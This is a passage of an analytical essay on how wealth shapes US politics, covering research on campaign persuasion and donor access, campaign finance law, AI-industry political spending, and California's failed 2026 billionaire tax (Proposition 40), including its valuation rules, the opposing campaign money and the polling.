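These percentages represent eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is very uncertain. The experiment also provides little evidence about legislation, since only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups.

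Nothing in the emails indicated that anyone had given to the member concerned, and the attendees were ordinary donors. Someone who gives $25 million to a super PAC can presumably expect better treatment. However, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found no evidence that donors got better responses to public records requests from city governments in five states. The two results are compatible, since a city is legally required to answer a records request while a member of Congress can choose whom to meet.

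### What campaign money does to voters

The evidence that campaigns change voters' minds is weak. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. They concluded that, on average, mail, phone calls and home visits do not affect which candidate people choose in a general election. Their best guess for television and online ads was also zero, though they had less evidence on those.

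Kalla and Broockman think campaign contact has little effect on votes because most people vote for their party, and by November have already heard whatever might have changed their minds. Early contact sometimes worked, but the effect faded before election day. Each side's ads cancelling out the other's doesn't explain the finding, because the experiments compared voters whom a campaign contacted with similar voters in the same race whom it didn't, and both groups saw the opponent's ads.

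Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label, so the AI networks' choice to spend most of their money in primaries looks sensible, whatever their results.

In the 2026 general election, Ken Paxton lost the Senate race in Texas and Vivek Ramaswamy lost the race for governor of Ohio, despite support from billionaires. Much of Elon Musk's money went to support Paxton, the Republican candidate, and the financier Jeff Yass was the top backer of Ramaswamy's campaign (Cameron, 2026, *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*).

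A candidate can also raise enough money without being the favorite of the rich. Kates, Manning and colleagues matched property values to donations in *Plutopopulism* (2025) and found that wealthy Americans gave Donald Trump far less in 2016 than they gave other presidential candidates of the period. He made up for it with new donors who were not wealthy. Even so, about 55% of the money from his identifiable donors in 2020 came from the wealthiest tenth of people in the data.

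All of this concerns who wins elections. Money could still influence Congress without changing any general-election result, because an elected politician may want to please a donor or keep that donor from funding a rival in the next primary.

### Why so little money, if policy is for sale?

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why people spent so little on politics when government decisions were worth so much. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) calculates, for example, that if an earlier estimate of how donations affected votes was right, $192,000 in contributions in 1985 bought the sugar industry more than $5 billion over five years.

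Companies donated much less than would be expected if returns like that were real and widely available. Of the 500 largest American companies, 40% had no political action committee, the kind of fund through which companies can organize donations to candidates. Such committees gave an average of $1,700 to a candidate when the law allowed $10,000. Ansolabehere and colleagues also found that only about one in four earlier studies supported the claim that contributions buy votes. They concluded that most people give to politics much as they spend on other things they enjoy or care about, and give more as they get richer.

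Kalla and Broockman argue that the amount donors spend can understate their influence. They compare judging influence by spending to police counting only the robberies in which someone fires a gun and concluding that guns hardly matter. If politicians avoid a subject because they fear an expensive campaign against them, the donor gets the result without spending anything. The campaign against Alex Bores may have deterred other politicians in this way.

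The sources of the money have also changed. In 2000, about 21 million people gave an average of $115 each. A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Billionaires are swaying elections everywhere* (2026) found that 300 billionaires and their close relatives gave more than $3 billion in 2024. That was 19% of all contributions in federal elections, up from 0.3% five presidential elections earlier. Cameron reports that 20 people gave over $2 billion in the 2026 midterms. *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026) found that labor unions had dropped out of the top 40 while cryptocurrency donors had moved up.

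These sums are still small for the people involved. In *Billionaires Buying Elections*, a report for a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, Welch (2026) counted $1.7 billion from 170 billionaire families by late August, or about 0.04% of their combined wealth.

Tullock's puzzle remains, and it may still be true that donors are mostly pursuing their convictions. But that idea is less reassuring than it was in 2002. A billionaire who gives purely out of conviction can move policy as far as one who expects a profit.

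### Influence outside elections

Elections are only one way to turn money into influence, and a tax on personal wealth would affect some of the others very little.

| Channel | Who usually pays | Likely effect of a personal wealth tax |
|---|---|---|
| Election spending | Mostly rich individuals, with some companies | Leaves donors with less, but doesn't touch company gifts |
| Lobbying | Companies and trade groups | None directly |
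| Access to officials | Donors and large employers | Small |
| Media ownership | Rich individuals or companies they control | Could force some owners to sell over many years |
| Philanthropy and research funding | Founders, foundations and companies | Might increase giving, because gifts reduce the taxable fortune |
| Threat to move investment | Companies | None, though founders might also threaten to leave |

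Research on elections gives some support to a personal tax. Babenko and colleagues found that most of the growth in political money after *Citizens United* came from wealthy individuals, although many people had expected it to come from corporations. However, they couldn't separate company donations from those of other organizations, and AI companies have been more willing than most to give openly. Anthropic, for example, gave $20 million to Public First Action. The Campaign Legal Center also says AI companies and executives gave millions to President Trump's 2025 inauguration, after he dropped the custom of limiting such gifts.

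Media ownership can move from a person to a company. Musk led the $44 billion purchase of Twitter, now X, in 2022. X later became part of xAI, which SpaceX now owns. A wealth tax could make Musk sell some SpaceX shares, but he would still control the company and, through it, X.

A wealth tax could also make philanthropy a more attractive way to influence policy. Under Senator Warren's bill, a founder who gave $1 billion to a foundation would normally save $30 million a year in wealth tax and could still help decide how the foundation spent the money. Foundations pay for policy institutes, university research and the training of people who later work in government. A chapter published by Brookings (2016) describes billionaires as pioneers of more activist forms of politics and philanthropy, and recommends better disclosure. Foundation money can do a lot of good, but donors can use it to decide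 which questions get studied, even if the researchers they fund don't agree with them.

Threatening to move investment may be the cheapest way for a company to influence policy, because officials only have to believe the threat. California depends heavily on income tax from stock pay, so its officials have a reason to listen to AI companies even if nobody makes a donation. States that want data centers have a similar incentive.

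Some billionaires take office themselves. A Washington Post review in the Star Tribune's *How billionaires took over American politics* found that at least 44 of the 902 US billionaires on the 2025 *Forbes* list, or their spouses, had held state or federal office in the previous ten years.

### What a tax would do to a political budget

If political influence depends on ability to pay, a one-time tax of 5% would do almost nothing to reduce the influence of a founder with $20 billion. Paying for an entire super PAC with a budget of $125 million would take about 0.6% of the founder's fortune before the tax and less than 0.7% of the remaining $19 billion after it.

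But rich people don't spend all they can afford on politics, so ability to pay may be the wrong test. *Rising Economic Inequality and Campaign Contributions from Very Wealthy Americans*, by Bonica and Rosenthal, followed the donations of people on the *Forbes* 400 lists from 1982 to 2014 and found that giving rose in proportion to wealth, more strongly among Republican donors than Democratic ones.

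If the same proportion held for a tax, the 5% levy would cut the $125 million budget to $119 million. With a steady share price, ten years of Warren's tax would cut it to $93 million, and ten years of the tax proposed by Senator Sanders and Representative Khanna to $77 million. A tax could therefore reduce political spending, as the campaigners say, but only modestly unless the rate was high and Congress kept the tax for many years.

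A rough estimate based on the same finding puts political spending by Anthropic's insiders far below the "billions more" in the warning about AI money shaping the rules. Anthropic's founders and employees have claims worth about $375 billion. If they gave 0.04% of that per election cycle, as Welch's billionaire families did, they would spend about $150 million, nearly twice what all the AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional races. A few unusually political insiders could easily push the figure higher, as Musk did.

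Supporters of a tax can fairly reply that its effect should be measured against what the fortune would become without it. If the share price rose 5% a year, an untaxed founder would have $33 billion after ten years and, at the same proportion of wealth, a political budget of $204 million. Under the Sanders and Khanna tax, the budget would stay at about $125 million. The tax would leave the founder as powerful as before but prevent a large increase in influence.

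Giving may not fall in proportion to wealth, however. Bonica and Rosenthal studied fortunes that rose and fell mostly with the economy, and a tax also gives the people it targets a new reason to spend. The Sanders and Khanna tax would cost this founder $7.6 billion over ten years, so a $125 million campaign against it would pay for itself if it raised the chance of stopping the tax by about 1.6 percentage points. Money from AI and technology fortunes has already helped fund the fight over California's billionaire tax.

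The evidence from donors' deaths doesn't settle this either, because a death removes a donor from politics, while a taxed donor can still take part with a somewhat smaller fortune and may resent the tax.

Another reply is that the revenue could pay for institutions that compete with private money. The 2024 federal election cost nearly $16 billion, according to Common Dreams, or about 3% of what Saez and Zucman expect Warren's tax to raise in its first year. The government could also hire AI experts to regulate the companies, or fund research that doesn't depend on the companies.

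I would qualify this argument because Congress could fund all of these things from other taxes, and a wealth tax would not guarantee that Congress funds them.

### Whether extreme wealth conflicts with democracy

Zucman's political case for taxing extreme wealth is that it undermines the roughly equal political power citizens are supposed to have in a democracy. He told the International Bar Association that extreme wealth seemed to belong to the past after World War II, but that the AI boom is now "minting billionaires by the day." Someone with hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for elections, buy a media company, fund research and hire lobbyists, and if the law blocks one of these, they can use another. The argument therefore doesn't depend on proving that one donation changed one vote. On this view, the only reliable protection is to prevent fortunes from becoming that large.

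This is a strong argument for a much heavier tax than most of those proposed. A founder who still has $12.4 billion after ten years of the Sanders and Khanna tax can do everything on that list, on a somewhat smaller scale. Someone who believes that such fortunes are incompatible with democracy should want rates high enough to shrink them further.

Opponents can point to Sweden, which has many billionaires for its size and no wealth tax, but is still a healthy democracy. This suggests that election rules, strong parties and public trust can limit money's influence on politics. Opponents can also argue that a country where only the government had large resources would have its own problems, and that wealthy people help to check the government and one another. Michael Bloomberg, for example, gave $57.9 million in the 2026 cycle, mostly to help Democrats, while Musk gave far more to Republicans.

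But rivalry among billionaires may not reliably protect everyone else. Voters who wanted strict AI rules in 2026 were lucky that some rich people agreed with them. On a question where the rich mostly agree, such as their own taxes, there may be no wealthy donor on the other side. That is also where Babenko and colleagues found the largest shift in Congress.

### Limits on spending, disclosure and public funding

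If the concern is political spending, the most direct remedy is to limit it. US law already limits a person's direct donations to a candidate to $3,500 per election. But less than 20% of the billionaire money that Welch counted went through committees with such limits. Michael Kang, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Cameron that the 2026 midterms showed "the collapse of campaign finance law."

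The Constitution is the main obstacle to limiting money in politics. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed limits on donations to candidates but struck down limits on spending, which it considered a form of speech. *Citizens United* extended that protection to companies, and two months later a federal appeals court lifted the limits on gifts to super PACs in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*.

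Overturning *Citizens United* would therefore do less than many people expect. Congress could again stop companies from paying for election ads, but under *Buckley*, Musk could still spend as much as he liked on ads in his own name. Congress could limit that spending only if the Court also overturned *Buckley* or a constitutional amendment allowed it. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

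Limits on gifts to super PACs might be easier to restore, because an appeals court struck them down, not the Supreme Court. Such limits would make it harder for donors to pool their money, although the richest could still pay for their own campaigns. Stricter rules against coordination with candidates would face fewer legal problems, since the Supreme Court protects outside spending on the assumption that it is independent.

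Disclosure requirements have much stronger legal support. Eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld them. Welch counted nearly $600 million in donations from undisclosed sources in the 2026 cycle. Knowing the source can matter to voters, but disclosure doesn't make anyone spend less. Musk gave $445 million even though nearly everyone who follows politics knew about his donations.

Public funding is legal if candidates can refuse it. Since 1976, the federal government has offered money to presidential candidates who agree to limit their spending. No major-party nominee has accepted the general-election grant since John McCain in 2008, because candidates can raise far more on their own. New York City instead matches small donations from residents at up to eight to one, so a $100 gift can be worth $900 to a candidate. This gives candidates a reason to seek out ordinary donors and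 lets them run without rich ones.

Public financing can't guarantee that a candidate will keep up with a super PAC. Arizona once gave publicly funded candidates extra money when opponents or outside groups outspent them, but the Supreme Court struck that down in 2011. It ruled that the extra money burdened the free speech of the people whose spending triggered it.

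## California's vote on a billionaire tax, and opinion polls

California voted on a wealth tax sixteen days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of every billionaire in the state. Opponents, led by Silicon Valley billionaires, spent $378 million against it. Voters rejected the tax and narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans such taxes.

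This vote comes closer than the congressional races to what the campaigner feared, because the largest donors were defending their own fortunes. It is still an imperfect test of the warning, because supporters presented the tax mainly as a way to pay for health care rather than to limit anyone's power, and it would have applied to oil or retail billionaires as well as AI founders.

### Who would have paid, and on what

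The tax covered people who lived in California on January 1, 2026, and were worth more than $1 billion on December 31 of that year. According to the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 40*, part of the official voter guide, the tax would have been due in 2027. It applied to shares, private businesses and intellectual property anywhere in the world, but generally not to real estate, pensions or retirement accounts. It also covered art and other valuables, unless they were outside California for at least 270 days of 2026.

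The early residency date was meant to stop billionaires from avoiding the tax by moving away during the campaign. In *Billionaire Tax Explained*, the California Budget & Policy Center expected opponents to challenge that date in court and considered the outcome uncertain.

Unlike Senator Warren's tax, this one applied to the whole fortune, not just the part above the threshold, as the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* points out. To avoid a sudden jump at $1 billion, the rate rose gradually from zero to 5% between $1 billion and $1.1 billion. A person with $1.05 billion would have owed 2.5%, or about $26 million, and a person with $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million, more than half of the $100 million above the threshold.

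Taxpayers could have paid in five yearly installments, with a 7.5% annual charge on the unpaid balance. This would have raised their total bill by up to about 15%.

The state would have had to spend 90% of the money on health care and the rest on education, food assistance and administering the tax. The measure also exempted the revenue from a constitutional rule that reserves part of the state's income for schools. It lost some important allies because of this exemption.

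### How it would have valued founders' shares

The California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws* values listed shares at their market price on December 31, 2026, about six weeks after Anthropic's debut. At the offering price of $83, a founder with 240 million shares would have owed about $1 billion. The seven founders together would have owed about $7 billion if they all lived in California on the residency date. Musk would have owed nothing because he lives in Texas.

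The founders' pledges to charity would not have reduced their tax. The measure disregarded any pledge that the charity couldn't legally enforce, and any pledge made after October 15, 2025. A founder who owed tax on $20 billion and then gave away $16 billion would have paid $1 billion in tax, a quarter of the remaining $4 billion. Even completed gifts might not have helped, because the measure added property given away after that date back to the taxpayer's taxable wealth.

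To value a taxpayer's stake in a private company, the state would have added the company's book value (its assets minus its debts in its own accounts) to 7.5 times its average yearly profit, then multiplied the total by the percentage the taxpayer owned. This formula alone could give a very low value for a company with large losses, such as OpenAI. The measure therefore also set a minimum, based on the price investors had paid in any share sale within the previous two years.

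Under the most disputed rule, the state would have presumed that a founder's percentage stake in a private company was at least as large as their percentage of the votes. Garry Tan gave the example of a founder with 3% of the stock and 30% of the votes. If the company was worth $10 billion, the founder's shares would be worth $300 million, but the state would presume they were worth $3 billion. The tax would be $150 million, half the shares' actual value.

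Tan was right about what the text said, but the founder could have overturned the presumption of a 30% valuation with an appraisal and "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding legal standard. The presumption also did not apply to publicly traded shares. The text was less clear about untraded special voting shares in a listed company, such as the Class F share that Anthropic's founders control.

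People whose wealth was nearly all in private companies could have postponed payment. If the tax would have exceeded the value of their listed investments, they could have agreed to pay the state 5% of whatever they later took out of those companies. If the companies failed, they would have owed little or nothing. Anthropic's founders could not have used this option once their company listed, even though a lock-up might have kept them from selling shares until spring.

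### How much it would have raised

Supporters said the tax would raise about $100 billion. That is 5% of the $2 trillion that the measure attributed to California's billionaires, so the estimate made little allowance for exempt property, avoidance or people leaving, unless share prices rose during the year. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* gave a more cautious estimate of tens of billions of dollars over several years, followed by a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax.

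Opponents expected the state to end up poorer. In the voter guide, they cited a study by Stanford economists that put the cost at $25 billion, because people and companies would leave and stop paying other taxes. CalTax, a taxpayers' association that campaigned against the measure, published *Proposition 40 White Paper Describes Wealth Tax Measure's Drafting Errors*, which cites an estimate by its author, Walczak, of $3.53 billion to $4.49 billion in lost revenue each year.

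These estimates differ so much mainly because the gain would come once and the loss could continue for decades. If the tax raised $50 billion and the state then lost $1 billion a year, the losses would take 50 years to cancel out the gain, ignoring interest. At $4 billion a year, they would take less than 13 years.

The yearly loss depends on who leaves and how much income tax they were paying. Boll and colleagues found that Larry Page and Sergey Brin each owed California 13 cents on their Google wealth in some recent years. The state would lose almost nothing if they moved in a year like that, but a great deal if they moved just before selling billions of dollars of stock. Other billionaires sell shares regularly or own profitable businesses, and their departure would cost the state more from the start.

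### The billionaires who left

Brin and Page were among several billionaires who began cutting ties with California before the vote, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay for eight years, and he and Meta agreed on a way for him to cover the tax bill and keep his share of the company.

The Ventura County Taxpayers Association's *Ballot Warning* cites a California Tax Foundation study that linked nine people's departures to the proposal and put the lost revenue at $2.77 billion a year. Both groups work on behalf of taxpayers. The figure depends on what those nine people would have paid if they had stayed, and some of them might have moved anyway, since Florida and Texas have no income tax.

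Nine people make up about 4% of the state's billionaires, but they could own a much larger share of the group's wealth. Supporters put Brin's fortune at nearly $300 billion, which would make his tax bill about $15 billion. If a court had found that he left before 2026, the state would have lost roughly 15% of the expected $100 billion.

The departures are evidence that a state wealth tax can drive away some of the people it targets, as research on American estate taxes also suggests. Because of them, the proposal may have cost California revenue even though it failed. Walczak argues that people who left because of the tax are unlikely to return.

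### Who paid for the campaign

Hwang (2026), in *It's official*, reported that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. Opponents spent $378 million, so supporters spent less than $38 million. The opponents' total was nearly five times what AI super PACs spent on this year's congressional races, and less than half of 1% of the $100 billion that supporters hoped to collect.

One committee, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million. Brin gave it over $100 million, according to ABC News. That was less than 1% of the tax he might have owed, so the gift would have made financial sense even if it only slightly improved the chance of defeating the measure. Other large donors included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, the venture capitalist John Doerr, and Patrick Collison, cofounder of Stripe.

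At least a quarter of the $378 million was AI money if Brin's Alphabet shares count as an AI fortune. Alphabet, Google's parent company, develops AI models and owns a large stake in Anthropic, and the AI boom has greatly increased Brin's wealth. But he was a billionaire long before the boom, and none of these four donors founded Anthropic or OpenAI. The campaign is therefore better evidence about technology billionaires in general than about insiders at newly listed AI companies.

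Some AI executives had argued for taxes on fortunes like theirs. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, Dario Amodei urged billionaires to support a good version of a tax on AI wealth, because otherwise they would get "a bad version designed by a mob." In California, billionaires who disliked the proposed tax defeated it and got a ban.

### Two measures written to cancel the tax

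Besides buying advertisements, the donors paid to put two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42, on the ballot. Both conflicted with the tax, Proposition 40. If either had passed with more votes than the tax, a court could have blocked the tax even if most voters had approved it.

The donors also benefited from paying people to collect signatures for the rival measures. Kiernan (2026), in *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes*, reports that the countermeasures forced the union behind the tax, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, to spend most of its available money on gathering signatures. This left the union little money to answer the advertisements, text messages and mailers that described the tax as a step toward taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts.

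That claim was mostly misleading. The measure exempted ordinary pensions and retirement accounts. It counted Roth accounts, whose withdrawals are usually tax-free, only for billionaires and only above $10 million. Legislators could have amended the law with a two-thirds vote, but only in ways that furthered its purpose of taxing billionaires once. Opponents had a better point when they said that California's constitution already let legislators tax people's savings, but that was true whether or not Proposition 40 passed.

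The campaign for Proposition 42 used the same theme. In the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 42*, the campaign focuses its arguments on teachers, firefighters and retirees and never mentions billionaires. A voter who knew only those arguments might not have realized that the measure would also protect Brin's shares.

### The results

The table's official numbers and summaries come from the California Secretary of State's *Quick Reference Guide*. The results come from Lost Coast Outpost's *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes* (2026) and, for the tax itself, from ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

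| Proposition | What it proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Make permanent an income tax increase on individuals who earn more than $371,000 | Passed |
| 40 | Tax billionaires' net worth once, at 5% | Failed, with 52% against |
| 41 | Cancel new taxes that bypass the state spending limit, and require audits | Failed |
| 42 | Ban new state taxes on owning financial assets and other personal property, and limit retroactive taxes | Passed, with 51.3% in favor |
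| 43 | Require a two-thirds vote for local special taxes proposed by voters | Failed |

The share of votes against the tax fell slightly as late ballots arrived, from the 52.8% Hwang reported on November 9 to 52% on November 20.

Proposition 3 keeps a tax increase that has been in place since 2012 and would have expired in 2031. It brings in $5 billion to $15 billion a year, and CalMatters' *Schools to get billions in funding with passage of Prop 3* (2026) reports that the money will go to schools and other services. The increase is part of the 13.3% top rate that Anthropic's employees pay when they receive their shares.

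### How much harder the ban makes a wealth tax

Only voters can repeal Proposition 42, because it is part of the state constitution. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) describes it as a new obstacle to future wealth taxes.

The union plans to try again in 2028, and the ban may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Proposition 40 was a constitutional amendment that needed only a simple majority, so a single new measure could repeal the ban and impose the tax, also by simple majority. But the union would have to persuade voters to remove a protection for their savings, which sounds less appealing than a tax on billionaires.

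The limit on retroactive taxes could matter more in practice. The next tax could not apply to people merely because they had lived in California before it took effect, so billionaires would have time to leave. Proposition 42 does not stop the state from raising its tax on income or on gains from selling shares, and it does not affect federal taxes.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of entrenchment as the campaigner means it. A few very rich people paid to put a rule on the ballot that protects their wealth, and it is now in the constitution of the state where most of them made their money. But a majority of voters had to approve it, and the same donors' other measure failed.

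### Money or a bad design?

The campaign for the tax blamed its defeat on opponents' spending, saying in a statement, "Buying an election is not the same as winning the debate." Opponents replied that voters had understood the risks.

The result was close enough that campaign spending could have decided it. If two or three voters in every hundred had switched sides, the tax would have passed. Advertising also tends to work better on ballot measures than in contests between parties, and Democratic voters got conflicting guidance because the state party supported the tax and the Democratic governor opposed it.

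Governor Gavin Newsom was one of the measure's earliest opponents. Hwang reports that he tried to negotiate it off the ballot and later endorsed Proposition 42. ABC News reports that when the union offered in June to cut the rate from 5% to 2%, his office said the tax was still fundamentally flawed. Newsom argues that a wealth tax in one state puts that state at a disadvantage, and he supports a national minimum tax instead. His position is consistent, but it applies to any state wealth tax, whatever its design.

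The measure's design lost it support among people who usually favor taxing the rich. The California Teachers Association opposed it and supported Proposition 3, which funds schools. Planned Parenthood's California affiliates, the state medical association and the firefighters' union also opposed it. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, called it "an unforced error" to spend nearly all the money on health care when other services would lose funding if billionaires left.

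Some of these doubts came before the advertising. The Information reports that when Dave Regan, the union's president, first described the plan to other labor leaders, some wanted him to drop it because they worried it would interfere with other efforts to tax wealth. These early objections are hard to reconcile with the supporters' claim that billionaires had "bought and paid for" the organizations on the other side.

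Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, offers a third explanation, that Californians have a long record of rejecting or limiting taxes at the ballot box. The other results on the ballot fit this explanation poorly, because the same voters kept a large tax on high incomes, refused to make local taxes harder to pass, and approved new local taxes for transit in the Bay Area and firefighting in Los Angeles.

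Proposition 3 is good evidence that voters were not simply protecting the rich, but it can't show that they objected to Proposition 40's design, because the two measures differed in too many other ways. Proposition 3 kept an existing income tax, had the teachers' union's support and did not face a $378 million campaign. Proposition 40 was a new kind of tax, and most of the state's political establishment opposed it. The evidence would be stronger if voters had approved a better-designed wealth tax despite the same spending, or rejected Proposition 40 without it.

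The two explanations also depend on each other. Opponents needed money to tell millions of people about the measure's flaws, and their spending was probably more effective because respected organizations agreed with the message. An advertisement in which Brin asked voters not to tax his fortune would have been much less persuasive than one with a teacher or a doctor.

### What the polls showed

Polls early in the year usually put the tax ahead. Wealthy opponents, who had an interest in finding low support, funded the first one, which Graham (2026) describes in *Poll Funded by Opponents of California's Wealth Tax*. The Los Angeles Times' *California's Proposed Billionaire Tax Gains Majority Support in New Poll* (2026) and Madden's *Proposed California billionaire tax shows early support in new poll* (2026) cover two March surveys from UC Berkeley. The May figure is from a Public Policy Institute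 of California survey, *Becerra, Hilton Lead Governor's Race*.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | People asked | In favor | Against or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents' own poll | January | 800 likely voters | 48% | Not reported |
| UC Berkeley and POLITICO | March | Likely voters | About 50% | 23% unsure |
| UC Berkeley and Los Angeles Times | March 9–14 | 5,019 registered voters | 52% | 33% against |
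| PPIC | May | Likely voters | 54% | Not reported |
| Election | November 3 | Actual voters | 48% | 52% against |

In August, another Berkeley poll produced contradictory headlines. KALW's *Poll* (2026) reported that a majority of likely voters supported the tax, while the Washington Examiner's *Majority of California voters don't back proposed wealth tax, poll shows* reported that a majority did not. NBC Palm Springs (2026) expected a closely divided vote. Support near 50% would explain the conflicting reports.

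Support in polls then fell by 6 points in the last two months, according to Lost Coast Outpost, as the campaign peaked. That timing fits the view that money defeated the tax.

But support fell by only 4 points between the larger March poll and the election, from 52% to 48%, while opposition rose by 19 points, from 33% to 52%. The 15% who were undecided in March could account for most of that rise. The opponents seem to have won mainly because undecided people voted no, rather than because many supporters changed their minds.

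These polls can't show that spending caused the change. Voters also heard from Newsom, the teachers' union and their doctors during those months, and they learned details of the measure that might have put them off without any advertising. Undecided people often vote no on a complicated ballot measure because that is the safer choice. The whole state was exposed to the campaign, so there is no similar group of voters who missed it to compare with.

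The polls also surveyed different groups of people. The larger March survey included registered voters who may not have voted in November, and it had a margin of error of 2.5 points either way. The difference between its 52% and PPIC's 54% in May could easily be due to chance. A fall of 6 points in comparable polls is less likely to be due to chance, but pollsters could still disagree about who is likely to vote.

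AllMind AI's *Majority of California voters back billionaire wealth tax* summarizes a February poll by the firm Nestpoint, in which 60% of likely voters supported the tax at first and 54% still did after hearing about economic risks. This suggests that the opponents' arguments could modestly reduce support. The poll doesn't show how months of repetition would affect voters, or how they would have answered if they had also heard the supporters' replies.

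In the final vote, most voters under 30 supported the tax, while about seven in ten of those 65 and older opposed it, according to the AP's voter survey. The advertisements may have contributed to this gap, since older people had the most reason to worry about retirement accounts. But PPIC had already found an age divide in May, before most of the campaign.

### Why a popular idea can lose

People who tell a pollster that billionaires should pay more tax may still vote against a particular measure because they object to its rate, its exemptions or its plan for the money. Robert Swonger, an auto glass technician near Sacramento, told the AP that he would like billionaires to have less money but planned to vote no, because he didn't think this kind of tax would work.

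Early polls also measure opinions that people have barely formed. When the Los Angeles Times published its March survey, the ballot strategist Brandon Castillo expected awareness of the tax to reach 80% or 90% by election day because voters would be "inundated with advertising." A poll about the tax alone leaves out the two other measures on the ballot that were designed to cancel it.

Polls about AI money, such as the one for Guardrails Alliance, have a similar weakness. They measure reactions to a candidate's AI backing on its own, but in an election the candidate also has a party, an opponent and positions on many other issues.

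Votes in other states are a better guide to what people will accept when they can see the details. Washington's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's voters adopted higher rates on high incomes, including 8.4% on income over $1 million. Far less money went into those campaigns than into California's. But like Proposition 3, these are taxes on income, so an AI founder who keeps all their shares would owe little or nothing under any of them.
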